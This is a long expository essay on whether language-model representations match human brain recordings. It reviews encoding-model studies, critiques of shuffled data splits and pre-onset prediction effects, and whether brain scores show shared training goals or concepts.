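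The same analysis explains most of the match between untrained networks and brain activity. GPT-2 has a separate list of numbers for each position in a text, which it adds to the representation of the token there. These numbers are random before training, but they are the same for every text, so the opening sentences of different passages have partly similar representations. Sentence length also affects the representations, because a step in the network's first layer turns numbers that average zero into numbers that average slightly above zero. When researchers add up the representations of all the tokens in a sentence, this small excess accumulates, so the total depends on the sentence's length. Position and length together accounted for 98.4% of the brain activity that untrained GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 100% in the other.

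This explanation may not cover every untrained network. In the podcast recordings, Hong and colleagues found that an untrained model did best at its bottom layer. Every occurrence of a word gets the same random numbers there, so the layer still carries information about which words are repeated. Neither explanation requires the transformer design to resemble the brain.

### The wider reanalysis and its limits

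Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended this work to 45 models on the same three data sets. The team included Idan Blank, who had also worked on the 2021 study. With contiguous splits, several of that study's conclusions no longer held. Once static word vectors such as GloVe were excluded, models that did well on one data set no longer tended to do well on the others. Brain scores also didn't reliably increase with a model's skill at predicting the next word, which matters for the claim that brains and models share a goal.

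Models that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, also lost their advantage over models that use the words on both sides, like BERT. Part of that advantage came from how researchers represented each sentence. The passage data has one fMRI response per sentence, but a language model produces a list of numbers for every token, so researchers have to reduce many lists to one. Schrimpf and colleagues used the list for the last token, which in these passages is always a full stop. When Hadidi and colleagues did the same, left-to-right models were significantly better in 51% of the comparisons on the passages. When they averaged or summed over all the tokens, the figure was below 10%.

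The simplest controls were position, word rate (the number of words in each sentence or brain image) and, for the passages, GloVe. Together, they accounted for over 85% of what GPT-2 XL explained in the passage data, over 80% in the ECoG data and nearly all of it in the story data. Adding GPT-2 XL to these controls significantly improved the prediction in about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes, and in none of the 60 brain regions in the story data. Three other language models, including a Llama model with 3 billion weights, gave similar results.

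These numbers should be generalized to the whole field only with caution. The data sets are small, which hurts a regression on 1,600 numbers more than a regression on five, so the comparison may be unfair to language models. GPT-2 XL explained almost nothing in the story data, so any percentage of what it explained is unstable. Word position is also an ambiguous control. In the ECoG data, activity at many electrodes increases from the first word of a sentence to the last, and the researchers who collected the data think this reflects the brain building up the meaning of the sentence. A feature that counts words would predict this increase, so the analysis would attribute it to position even though the cause may be comprehension.

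Samuel Nastase raised some of these problems in June 2025 when he reviewed the preprint on his website. In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), he calls the paper "unequivocally correct" about certain errors in earlier work, but warns that some readers would "throw the baby out with the bathwater." He found that Caucheteux and King had used contiguous splits, as had the studies from Uri Hasson's group at Princeton. Alexander Huth's group typically tests its encoding models on an entire story left out of training. Nastase has worked on many of the Princeton studies, including the one by Hong and colleagues, and he admits that his selection of studies is biased. But Hadidi and colleagues later did their own count and found that only one of 28 studies using other data sets had shuffled its splits.

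Nastase also questioned the choice of voxels. Researchers usually find the language network by comparing responses to sentences and non-words, which favors voxels with a uniformly high response to any sentence. But an encoding model can only predict how responses differ between sentences. If the response is always high, there is little variation to predict, and position and word rate may predict it unusually well. He thought the results might differ in other parts of the brain, where many researchers have found good brain scores.

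The title of the preprint by Hadidi and colleagues referred to "illusions of alignment" that "emerge from fragile methods." The published title refers instead to "spurious alignment" that "can emerge" from such methods. Hadidi and colleagues now limit their conclusions to the three data sets and write that their results don't imply that the field in general has failed.

### A stricter test

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, found a broader negative result on other data. None of 146 comparisons passed any of four tests. First, the model had to predict brain activity better than both simple baselines and deliberately damaged or scrambled alternatives. Second, its pattern of relations to different parts of the brain had to resemble the pattern of relations among those parts. Third, removing one kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, had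 to worsen predictions of the matching brain responses more than predictions of other responses. Fourth, the score had to come reasonably close to the agreement between one brain recording and another.

These 146 failures are not independent, because 134 of the comparisons use a single set of MEG recordings and the other 12 use two sets of recordings made with electrodes inside the skull. Jia tested six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights, and worked from processed data rather than the raw recordings. He is the paper's only author, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis yet.

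The tests are also very strict. To pass the first, a model has to beat the best of its scrambled alternatives, not the average one. Some of these alternatives keep much real information about language. One, for example, swaps the labels on the model's layers, although neighbouring layers contain much the same information. Jia acknowledges that his controls can absorb some genuine effects of language, and that requiring success on every test can produce a negative label despite partial evidence. He defends this by saying that his tests are meant for strong claims about shared structure or mechanisms.

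A more basic worry is that the models predicted almost nothing in Jia's data. Only 35 of 414 comparisons at the first stage had a positive correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Yet one of his data sets was the podcast recordings, where Hong and colleagues found that language models predicted the chosen electrodes better than GloVe did. Something in Jia's processing may have lost the signal. His method did detect an artificial signal, and it also worked when he used one brain recording in place of the model to predict another, in a data set of people watching films. But it failed when he used one patient's brain activity to predict another's in the podcast data, so the test can't reveal much about whether a language model is like a brain.

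Jia's paper gives a good reason not to treat a positive score alone as a sign of shared structure. At the first stage, 196 of the 414 comparisons beat the simple baseline, but all 196 lost to at least one scrambled alternative. A researcher who had tested against only the simple baseline could have reported all of them as successes.

### How much of the match survives

In the passage data, GPT-2 XL predicts 3 to 4% of the variance when whole passages are held out. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated a ceiling for these data at a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variance. By this very rough comparison, the model predicts about a third of the predictable variance. The true fraction could be quite different, since the two studies average their scores in different ways.

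Much of that third doesn't require a language model. Feghhi and colleagues tested what GPT-2 XL adds by picking the best combination of features for each voxel separately. Position, length and word vectors then predicted 2.9% of the variance in one experiment and 4.8% in the other. Including GPT-2 XL raised these figures by less than one percentage point each, to 3.6% and 5.3%.

The studies with more participants or more natural language point to a larger role for context, but they used weaker controls. Caucheteux and King compared a model's middle layers, which combine words, with its bottom layer, which treats each word alone. The bottom layer's score peaked at about 0.052 in the left superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex above the ear. Combining words added about 0.012 in the superior temporal gyrus and 0.016 in the lower frontal cortex. Both the scores and the gains are small, but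 the gains were highly consistent across about 100 people. Language models also did markedly better than GloVe in the podcast recordings. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) found that the correlations with fMRI survive reducing the number of dimensions in the representations, and that they are specific to models trained on human language.

The first step of the argument therefore holds in a modest form. Language models predict some brain activity that simple features don't, and the evidence for this is better outside the three data sets that made the claim famous. But "nearly 100%" is no longer a fair description of the match, and much of the remaining match comes from information about single words. This weakens the case for humanlike AI more than it weakens the case for language models as tools in neuroscience. GloVe vectors, which come from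 counts of which words occur near each other, also predict brain activity, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that GloVe has a humanlike mind.

It is still uncertain how much context adds in longer, more natural recordings, because few studies have controlled for position. Antonello and colleagues, who did, found that fMRI signals drift during the first 100 seconds of a story, and they removed that stretch from their test data. Feghhi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gap between language models and simple features may be much larger in data sets with many hours of recordings per person, such as the one LeBel and colleagues released.

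## Does the match show that the brain shares the model's training goal?

Two findings support step 2 of the argument, which holds that brains and language models match because both predict upcoming words. Models that are better at predicting the next word have tended to get higher brain scores. Researchers can also use a word's representation to predict some of the listener's brain activity from before the word begins, an effect known as pre-onset encoding. Other groups have reproduced both findings on new data, but they have also found explanations for both that don't require the brain to predict anything.

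The brain could predict words while a person listens without having learned language by predicting words and correcting its errors. Only the claim about learning concerns a training goal. Similarly, a chess player can often guess an opponent's next move without having learned chess by guessing moves. Someone could therefore believe that the brain predicts, doubt that it learns by predicting, and think that encoding models are a poor way to establish either.

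Many neuroscientists find both claims attractive because of predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and uses the errors to improve its picture of the world.

### Better predictors and higher brain scores

Schrimpf and colleagues took the correlation between prediction skill and brain score as a sign that the brain's language system is built for prediction. That correlation wasn't reliable once Hadidi and colleagues used contiguous splits, but it is strong in other data. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) scanned five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, and tested their encoding models on a separate story. They compared 97 representations from word vectors, GPT-2, BERT, translation systems and programs that label parts of speech or names, and found a correlation of 0.85 between skill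 at predicting the next word and brain score.

They then looked for other properties that also correlated with brain score. For each representation, they measured how much it helped to predict the other 96, and this general usefulness correlated with brain score at 0.86. They also measured how well each representation predicted a middle layer of a system that translates English into German, and that correlated with brain score at 0.78. If the correlation between word prediction and brain score showed that the brain's goal is to predict words, the translation result would show that its goal is to translate English into German, even though none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

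Antonello and Huth think that all three correlations have a common cause. To predict words well, a network has to learn many features of language, such as parts of speech, the topic, and whom "she" refers to. The same features help with translation. If the brain also represents them, they help predict brain activity, whatever the brain's own goal is.

Their other test used the layers of a single model. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and its representations change gradually from a description of the input at the bottom to a guess about the next word at the top. Skill at predicting the next word rises almost all the way up, but brain scores peak about 60 to 80% of the way up and then fall steeply. An average over the brain could hide a small region that does represent predictions, so they fitted three encoding models for every voxel, using the ninth layer, the twelfth layer, and both together.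 Adding the twelfth layer to the ninth should improve the score in any region that represents predictions as the top layer does, but it made no significant improvement anywhere in the cortex.

This is good evidence that the brain activity visible to fMRI doesn't resemble GPT-2's final guess. It is weaker evidence about the training goal, because next-token training also produced the ninth layer. The top layer has to choose between some 50,000 tokens, and a brain that predicts roughly what a speaker means doesn't need to make a choice like that. Antonello and Huth call this looser kind of prediction "exceedingly plausible" but complain that nobody has defined it well enough to test. They argue that the correlation would probably exist even if predictive coding were false, but stress that their results aren't evidence against the theory.

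### Brain activity before a word begins

Pre-onset encoding looks like more direct evidence. The best-known demonstration is *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, by Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022). They used the ECoG data that Zada and colleagues later released, recorded from nine patients listening to a podcast. They argued that brains and language models share three principles: both predict the next word before it arrives, measure surprise by comparing the prediction with the actual word, and represent words in context.

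The researchers first tested volunteers who had no electrodes. Groups of 50 went through a transcript of the podcast and typed a guess for each next word, seeing at most the ten words before it. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, against 6% for someone who always guesses "the". GPT-2's top guess was right for 36% of the words, and the volunteers' most common guess for 37%. Words that were easier for the volunteers to predict also tended to be easier for GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.79. People can therefore predict words about as well as GPT-2 when asked to. To find out whether they also do so spontaneously, the researchers turned to the patients, who were simply listening.

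Goldstein and colleagues fitted a separate regression at each time lag. They used GloVe vectors because GPT-2's representation of a word already contains information about the words before it. The regressions performed above chance from about 800 milliseconds before a word's onset, which is more than two words earlier at the podcast's pace. They also performed better before onset for words that GPT-2 had predicted correctly. The researchers concluded that the brain was already activating a representation of the coming word.

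The researchers knew that neighbouring words are related, so they tried several controls, and the effect remained in each. They removed the information about the previous word from each vector. They also replaced GloVe with arbitrary vectors, lists of random numbers that identify a word but contain no information about its meaning. With these arbitrary vectors, they also dropped every pair of neighbouring words that occurred more than once.

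In one test, they looked only at words that GPT-2 had guessed wrongly. Before each word began, the vector for GPT-2's wrong guess predicted brain activity better than the vector for the actual word. Once the word began, the vector for the actual word was the better predictor. We would expect this result if listeners had made the same wrong guesses and then heard the actual words.

The evidence for the other two principles is less relevant to whether the brain and the model share a goal. Brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word's onset was higher for surprising words, an effect researchers had known about for decades. GPT-2's representations, which depend on context, predicted brain activity better than GloVe did, but networks trained to translate or to fill in blanks also represent words in context.

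### Predictions over longer spans

Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, looked for predictions in the brain that reach further ahead. They used fMRI recordings of 304 people who each listened to about 26 minutes of stories. They first predicted the recordings from GPT-2's representation of the current word. Then they added a "forecast window", made from GPT-2's representations of seven consecutive later words, and measured how much the brain score improved.

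Brain scores rose most, by 23% on average, when the window ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds. The best distance was longer for frontal areas than for temporal ones, and longer for information about meaning (eight words) than for information about grammar (five). The researchers also trained GPT-2 further to predict both the next word and its own representation of the word eight places ahead. This raised brain scores in frontal and parietal areas by a little over 2%.

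If Caucheteux and colleagues are right, their results support predictive coding but are evidence against the claim that the brain and the model have the same goal. In their account, the brain predicts at several distances and levels of abstraction at once. They call this organization "at odds with" that of current language models, most of which learn to predict only the next word.

### How a regression can appear to look ahead

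The main objection to both studies is that the regression may succeed because it can infer earlier words from later ones, rather than because the brain predicts upcoming words. Suppose a listener hears "the Statue of Liberty". Half a second before "Liberty" begins, the brain is still responding to "Statue". The researcher uses the regression to predict brain activity at that moment from the vector for "Liberty". In the regression's training data, "Liberty" has usually come after "Statue of", so the regression has learned to associate the vector for "Liberty" with the activity that "Statue" evokes. It therefore predicts the activity well even if the listener did not expect "Liberty".

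Most such dependencies are looser than this. "Leaves" makes it more likely that the previous word was "green", and "goes" makes "he" more likely than "they". These dependencies also explain why scores before onset are higher for predictable words. A word is predictable when it is closely tied to the words before it, which also makes those words easier to infer from it.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They first confirmed that the effect exists in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, over 85,000 words. Pre-onset encoding appeared in all three, whether the researchers used GPT-2, GloVe or arbitrary vectors. Pre-onset scores were also 17 to 46% higher for predictable words, depending on the person.

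Next they ran the same analysis on systems that contain the words but can't predict them. In one version, they replaced the brain recording with the GloVe or arbitrary vector of whatever word the narrator was speaking at the time. In the other, they replaced it with the loudness of the speech and its energy in eight frequency bands. The regression then had to use the vector for "Liberty" to predict the sound of the narrator saying "Statue".

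Both systems showed both signs of prediction. The regressions performed above chance before a word began, and they did better when the word was predictable. A sound recording cannot predict words, so the effect in the recording must come from dependencies between the words. The researchers got the same result with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

In another data set, 27 people listened to stories read by a computer voice whose speed and pauses the experimenters had varied. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings. This is what one would expect if the brain recordings simply follow the structure of the speech, but there was also far less data per person, which could explain why the recordings didn't show the advantage.

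The test with wrong guesses has the same weakness. GPT-2 bases its guess on the preceding words, so the guess contains information about them. If a speaker says "the Statue of Lenin" and GPT-2 has guessed "Liberty", the vector for "Liberty" will probably predict the brain's response to "Statue" better than the vector for "Lenin" does. Goldstein and colleagues would have seen the same pattern whether or not their patients had guessed anything.

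### Why removing the previous word doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to remove from each word's vector whatever it shares with the previous word's vector. Schönmann and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "You know my methods". They fit a regression that predicts the vector for "know" from the vector for "You", then subtract the prediction and keep the remainder. They do the same for "my" and "methods", predicting each from the word before it. The remainders no longer predict the preceding words' vectors, so the correction seems to have worked.

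But when the researchers used the remainders to predict the *sound* before each word, both signs of prediction came back. The subtraction guarantees only that a word's remainder is unrelated to the previous word's vector. The remainder can still be related to the previous word's sound and to the brain's response to that sound. The remainder for "Liberty" still identifies the word, and the sound before "Liberty" is still usually "Statue of", so the regression can learn the connection again. In the equation y = Xw + error, the correction changes X (the word vectors), but the dependencies are also in y (the sound or the brain response).

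Removing repeated word pairs failed in the same way, because the regression still predicted the sound before a word's onset better than chance, even with arbitrary vectors. Related words can be separated, as in "Statue of Liberty", and grammar restricts what can come before a word even when the exact pair is new.

One reviewer for eLife wondered whether the distinction makes sense, since people are statistical learners who pick up on dependencies between words, and perhaps that is all prediction is. Schönmann and colleagues replied that representing a stimulus that contains dependencies, as a sound recording does, differs from using those dependencies to generate a prediction. The distinction holds up, because a written transcript contains all the dependencies of the speech but makes no predictions. Another reviewer asked whether any true anticipation remains after accounting for the dependencies.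 Schönmann and colleagues answered that they aimed to find out what counts as evidence for prediction, and that nobody can fully account for the dependencies within this kind of analysis.

They propose a benchmark instead. Pre-onset encoding should count as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger in the brain than in a system that can't predict, such as the sound. Their own MEG data didn't meet this standard, but brain recordings are far noisier than sound recordings, so a brain that did predict could still fail to meet it. They suggest that ECoG, which is less noisy, might do better.

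In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary published alongside the final version, Antonello (2026) calls this explanation the "mirage" pathway. He adds that encoding models can't establish causes on their own because they are correlational, and he calls for experiments that intervene.

### Looking for the coming word itself

Azizpour and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tried to avoid the problem by asking what the activity before onset represents. They used the Sherlock Holmes and podcast recordings and kept the training and test sets apart in time, whereas Goldstein and colleagues had shuffled their splits. Pre-onset encoding still appeared. It also remained when they removed the influence of the eight preceding words from each vector, although the sound experiments show why that isn't conclusive.

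The researchers then trained an encoding model on brain activity about 300 milliseconds after word onset, when the response to a word is clearest, and tested it on activity before onset. If the brain activates "Liberty" in advance, in the same form as when it hears the word, the encoding model should also work on the earlier activity. It worked only in a short stretch just before onset, which could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the effect. Even this overlap disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the earlier activity that they could predict from the later activity. Most of the pre-onset encoding remained, so it must have come from something other than an early copy of the response to the word.

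They also repeated the forecast analysis of Caucheteux and colleagues with these faster recordings. Adding the next word's vector improved the score, but only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words in the stories were 230 to 240 milliseconds apart, so the listener was already hearing the next word by then. Vectors of past words improved the score straight away. The researchers suspect that the fMRI result arises because the method is slow. One brain image covers 1.5 seconds and combines the words within it into something like the meaning of a phrase. fMRI may therefore pick up an expectation about where a sentence is heading, which recordings of single words would miss.

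The reviewers disagreed about how much this rules out. One objected that the brain might represent a predicted word differently from a word it has just heard. The prediction could be compressed, for example, or spread over several candidates. Azizpour and colleagues accepted this objection for the first analysis but not for the second. They replied that if the brain represented the next word in any form that a linear regression can detect, adding that word's vector should have improved the score before the listener heard the word.

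The reply is strong against single, confident predictions, but weaker if the brain keeps several candidates in play.

Another reviewer pointed out that a regression might relearn some dependencies here too. A third noted that GPT-2's context was only 50 tokens, shorter than in earlier studies, and that the preprint mostly lacked significance tests. The researchers have promised to use a longer context and add the tests.

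### When prediction skill and brain match come apart

If a shared goal explains the match, we might expect a model to become more brainlike as it gets better at the goal. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this in *From Language to Cognition* by following models through training on about 300 billion tokens. The models' match to the brain hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply until about 8 billion. It rose with prediction skill until about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, after which the correlation faded.

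The models' resemblance to human readers changed in a similar way. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probability a model gave each word with how long 180 people took to read it. Early in training, models that matched the brain better also matched the reading times better. Late in training, this relationship reversed in the larger models. The researchers think these models had become better than people at predicting words and had begun to use statistical patterns that people don't notice.

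This shows that better prediction doesn't keep making a model more brainlike. It doesn't refute a shared goal, because even if the brain also aims to predict, it would stop resembling a model that had become better at prediction than people are. Once brain match levels off, it also varies too little to correlate strongly with anything, which is partly why its correlation with prediction fades.

Brain match also tracked scores on grammar tests more closely than scores on reasoning tests. This is roughly what one would expect, since the researchers measured the match only in the language network. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2023) attribute the match more to word meanings than to grammar in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*. The two results are compatible if models learn common word meanings at about the same stage as grammar.

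A common objection to comparing models with people is that models need far more text. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that models predict brain responses even after a developmentally realistic amount of training. A child who hears 25,000 words a day has heard about 90 million by the age of ten. The models in *From Language to Cognition* had barely improved by that point, which is a little puzzling, but a model can go through a small collection of text many times, and this may explain the difference. Hosseini and colleagues used only two models and one set of brain data. Their result weakens the objection about quantity, but a child and a model could need similar amounts of language and still learn from it in different ways.

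*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect of prediction in fMRI recordings of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers listening to *The Little Prince* in their own language. The language models predicted activity in many of the same brain regions in all three groups. But the layers best at predicting words didn't systematically have the highest brain scores, and representations that depend on context didn't consistently score higher than word vectors that ignore it.

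The main models in this study were versions of BERT, so they matched the brain without being trained to predict the next word. The study could have missed some effects of context, because the models saw only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, and the researchers averaged brain activity within each of 416 large regions.

### Prediction without encoding models

The brain may still predict upcoming words, and Schönmann and colleagues say they don't question that prediction plays a role in language. People read predictable words faster, and their brains respond differently to unexpected ones. Some of these effects may reflect the effort of fitting a surprising word into the sentence after it arrives, which is why brain activity recorded before the word seemed such valuable evidence. Other methods also point to prediction. *Characterizing directional dynamics of semantic prediction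 based on inter regional temporal generalization* (2025) used earlier MEG signals in one brain area to decode later signals in another, and found that frontal areas send predictions back to temporal areas.

There is much less evidence that people learn language by predicting it. Goldstein and colleagues left this question to future studies, and they thought it likely that the brain has other learning objectives too. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) nevertheless lists learning from errors as one of three principles of language models for which researchers have begun to find counterparts in the brain. A brain response to a surprising word shows at most that the brain registers an error. To count as learning, the error would also have to change how the person handles language afterwards, as an error in next-token training changes a model's weights.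 An encoding model fitted to half an hour of listening can't detect such a change, because researchers fit it as if the listener's brain stayed the same throughout the story.

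## Does a good match mean that brain and model use the same concepts?

Step 3 of the argument is that brains and language models arrive at the same concepts because they share a goal. The evidence for a shared goal is weak, and a high brain score alone doesn't show shared concepts either, though some people treat it as a sign of them. The score is high whenever a regression can extract the right information from somewhere in the model, even if the model arranges that information differently from the brain or doesn't use it.

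### Information, arrangement and use

Saying that a brain and a model share the concept of an animal could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that something in the model varies with the brain's response to animals. A stronger claim is that the model also represents the same things as similar, so that in both a mouse is closer to an elephant than to a pebble. The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept as people do. People who learn that an unfamiliar thing is an animal infer that it eats and can be hurt, and they treat it accordingly. A model that shares the concept in this sense would draw similar inferences.

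A spreadsheet with a column that marks every animal with a 1 contains information about which entries are animals, but hardly anyone would say that it has the concept of an animal. Encoding models test for information in a system's representations, and representational similarity analysis tests how those representations are arranged. Neither method tests how the system uses them.

### Four objects and one voxel

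Two systems can contain the same information but arrange it differently. For example, suppose a model represents objects with two numbers, one for animacy (1 for animals, 0 for lifeless things) and one for size (1 for large, 0 for small). A second model is identical except that its animacy values are ten times smaller. Suppose also that one voxel in a person's brain responds only to animals.

| Object | First model (animacy, size) | Shrunken model (animacy, size) | Voxel |
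|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 1 |
| Elephant | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) | 1 |
| Pebble | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Truck | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

An ordinary regression predicts the voxel perfectly from either model. It gives animacy a weight of 1 in the first model and 10 in the shrunken one, and it gives size a weight of 0 in both. But the distances between objects differ. In the first model, the mouse is at a distance of 1 from both the elephant and the pebble. In the shrunken model, it is still at a distance of 1 from the elephant but only 0.1 from the pebble. If the shrunken model generalized to the nearest object first, it would extend the fact that mice need food to pebbles before elephants.

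The ridge penalty weakens this point, because it is 100 times as large for a weight of 10 as for a weight of 1. With λ at 0.1 and all the values centred on zero, ridge regression explains 99% of the voxel's variance from the first model but only 17% from the shrunken one. Real encoding models therefore rely more on features that vary a lot within the language model.

But this protection is limited. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is still 1 for both models, because the shrunken model's predictions have the right pattern and are only too small. Researchers also choose λ separately for each model, and a λ of 0.001 brings the shrunken model back to 99%. Real data is noisy, and λ has to suit thousands of numbers at once, so shrinking a feature probably does lower the score somewhat.

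Distance-based measures detect the change more directly. If the brain arranges the four objects as the first model does, the correlation between the brain's six distances and those of the shrunken model is only 0.50. But these measures depend on which objects the researchers choose. If researchers show people only small animals and large vehicles, animacy and size always change together, and a model that represents only size gets a perfect score with either method.

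Two systems can arrange objects identically and still use that arrangement differently. For example, two robots could both represent the objects exactly as the first model does. If a barn with a mouse and a truck inside caught fire, one robot might decide by animacy and rescue the mouse, while the other might decide by size and rescue the truck. Comparing the distances between objects in the two robots' representations would not reveal this difference.

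### How much information does a match need?

A typical brain score seems to depend on fairly coarse information. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) replaced a language model's representations with the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the input mention a specific location?" They had language models answer 606 questions about every ten-word stretch of 20 hours of stories, then used fMRI recordings of three people to select the 35 most useful questions.

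These 35 answers predicted brain activity with an average correlation of 0.097. Across eight people, they did 12% better than representations from LLaMA, a language model from Meta, but that is a difference in correlation of only about 0.01. Nastase, who reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2026), thought it fairer to say that the two performed "on par". LLaMA did clearly better for one of the three people whose brain maps he compared, and the researchers had given it only ten words of context.

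The result was weaker in the ECoG recordings from the podcast, where the questions roughly matched GPT-2 XL only after the researchers added features describing the sound of the speech. Nastase points out that the questions alone were among the worst predictors.

A list of 35 ones and zeros can't infer anything, yet it equals a language model's brain score in fMRI, so reaching that score doesn't require using concepts. Producing the list does take some understanding, since a language model had to answer the questions, so the result doesn't show that language models lack concepts. This test can't distinguish a system that has concepts from a list of labels. The result also fits Antonello and Huth's view that brain scores reflect how many features of language a representation captures.

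The brain does seem to carry the information in these questions. Singh and colleagues wrote new stories in which each paragraph emphasized one question, such as whether the text mentions a location, and played them to one participant. In the best-predicted 1% of voxels, the measured responses had an average correlation of 0.43 with the responses the encoding model implied.

But the questions don't have to be the brain's own categories. Nastase notes that rotating the features would leave the predictions unchanged but give the weights a different meaning. In the four-object example, we could replace animacy and size with two features that aren't concepts people have, "animacy plus size" and "animacy minus size". Half the sum of these two features is animacy, so a regression can still predict the voxel perfectly. The distances between the objects also keep the same proportions, so a distance-based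 measure can't distinguish the two descriptions either.

### Which part of the model matches?

The shrunken model in the example matched the brain through a feature that hardly affected the model's own arrangement. Two studies from 2026 looked for something similar in real language models, and their results support different conclusions.

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) asked how many dimensions of a model's representations an encoding model needs. Their data were the podcast recordings, recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people watching the film *Cars 2*, and the fMRI data of LeBel and colleagues. They used reduced-rank regression to find the few directions in each model that best predicted brain activity. A direction is a weighted combination of the model's numbers, like "animacy plus size".

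Between 1 and 3% of the dimensions were enough to recover the full brain score. In the podcast data, this came to about 20 directions on average. When Paris and Finn instead kept the directions along which the model's representations varied most, they generally needed hundreds. The directions that matter for predicting the brain are therefore different from those that account for most of the variation in the model. Directions found in some participants also worked well for a participant whose data the researchers had left out, so they aren't just quirks of one person's recordings. They carried over less well from one data set to another.

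A language model could therefore change a great deal without much effect on its brain score. The model and the brain may still have more than 20 directions in common, because noisy recordings reveal only the strongest effects. A shared direction that shows up faintly in the data wouldn't improve the score.

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute found a closer correspondence in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026). They used fMRI recordings of eight people who heard 200 varied sentences three times each in an unusually powerful scanner. To make the language model easier to interpret, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's representations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

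Their autoencoder ordered about 32,000 features from most to least general. Its training forced the earliest features to roughly approximate the whole representation by themselves, while later ones added detail. The encoding models relied disproportionately on the first 128 features, or 0.4% of the total. The brain therefore seems to follow features that account for much of the language model's representation, rather than ones that account for little of it. This is better evidence for a shared arrangement than a brain score is.

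It isn't obvious how this fits with the results of Paris and Finn. Both results could be right if brain activity follows a few of the 128 general features while other features account for most of the variation in the model. Neither team ran the other's analysis, and the studies also used different models. Paris and Finn represented single words, while Lepori and colleagues averaged over whole sentences.

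Some of the general features concern places and scenes, people taking part in events, or emotions and relationships. But one of the two that the encoding models used most often tracks how many tokens a sentence contains. All the sentences had the same number of words, so this feature mainly reflects whether they contain rare words that the software splits into several tokens. In one frontal region of the language network, the language model's features did not significantly improve predictions of brain activity based only on the average surprise of the words in each sentence. They helped more in the temporal regions.

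The study also found that, in five of the eight people, voxels that followed a set of features about people and relationships were concentrated outside the main language areas, near the left temporoparietal junction. Other studies have linked this region to thinking about what others believe. About 80% of these voxels fell within the region's usual boundaries, although the researchers hadn't used location to select them. This partly answers the objection that the match concerns only the language network. However, responding to sentences about people is very different from reasoning about their beliefs, and the researchers didn't test the participants on that.

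Lepori and colleagues warn that general features may have an advantage in matching brain scans because each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. Fine distinctions between neighbouring neurons would cancel out, whatever concepts the person had.

A single score also doesn't show which features produced it. In ECoG recordings, *Back to the Feature* found that the features that predicted activity differed between the temporal and frontal language areas, and between the periods before and after the start of a word. Two models could therefore get the same score from different features.

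There is also evidence that the shared information concerns meaning and not just the form of words. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) measured how consistently each voxel responded to the same concept in different formats, such as sentences and pictures. Language models better predicted the responses of the more consistent voxels. This was true even in a region that processes images but not language. There, how well the model predicted a voxel had a correlation of 0.33 with the voxel's consistency and only 0.01 with its selectivity for language. This makes it less likely that the match is a by-product of word length or sentence position, but it is still evidence that brain and model share information, not that they use the same concepts.

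### Laying one arrangement over the other

In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), an early attempt to compare arrangements, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to use a person's fMRI response to identify the word they had read. One of their methods, Procrustes analysis, rotates the brain's arrangement of words as a rigid shape to lay it over the model's. Unlike a regression, it can't stretch one axis more than another, so it couldn't correct the shrunken model in the example.

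The researchers took brain responses from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, rotated each response into the model's space, and listed the ten nearest words out of 1,291. With the best language models, the list included the right word up to 25% of the time, compared with about 6% for fastText, an older kind of word vector, and less than 1% for guessing. Larger models generally did better, and ridge regression and a distance-based comparison showed the same trend.

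This is evidence that the arrangement is shared, but only roughly, because the right word was missing from the list at least three times out of four. The kind of leak that inflated the 2021 brain scores may also have improved this result somewhat. Each word was on the screen for half a second, but the scanner took an image only every two seconds, so the researchers smoothed the images over time to give each word its own response. Neighbouring words therefore had very similar responses, and the test words could still have neighbours in the fitting data.

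Li and colleagues also discuss an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell. Newman argued that sharing a structure is trivial, because for any pattern of points, some relation among things in the world has the same pattern. This objection doesn't defeat the comparison, because the researchers fixed both relations beforehand (distances between brain responses and distances between a model's representations), and the two could easily have disagreed.

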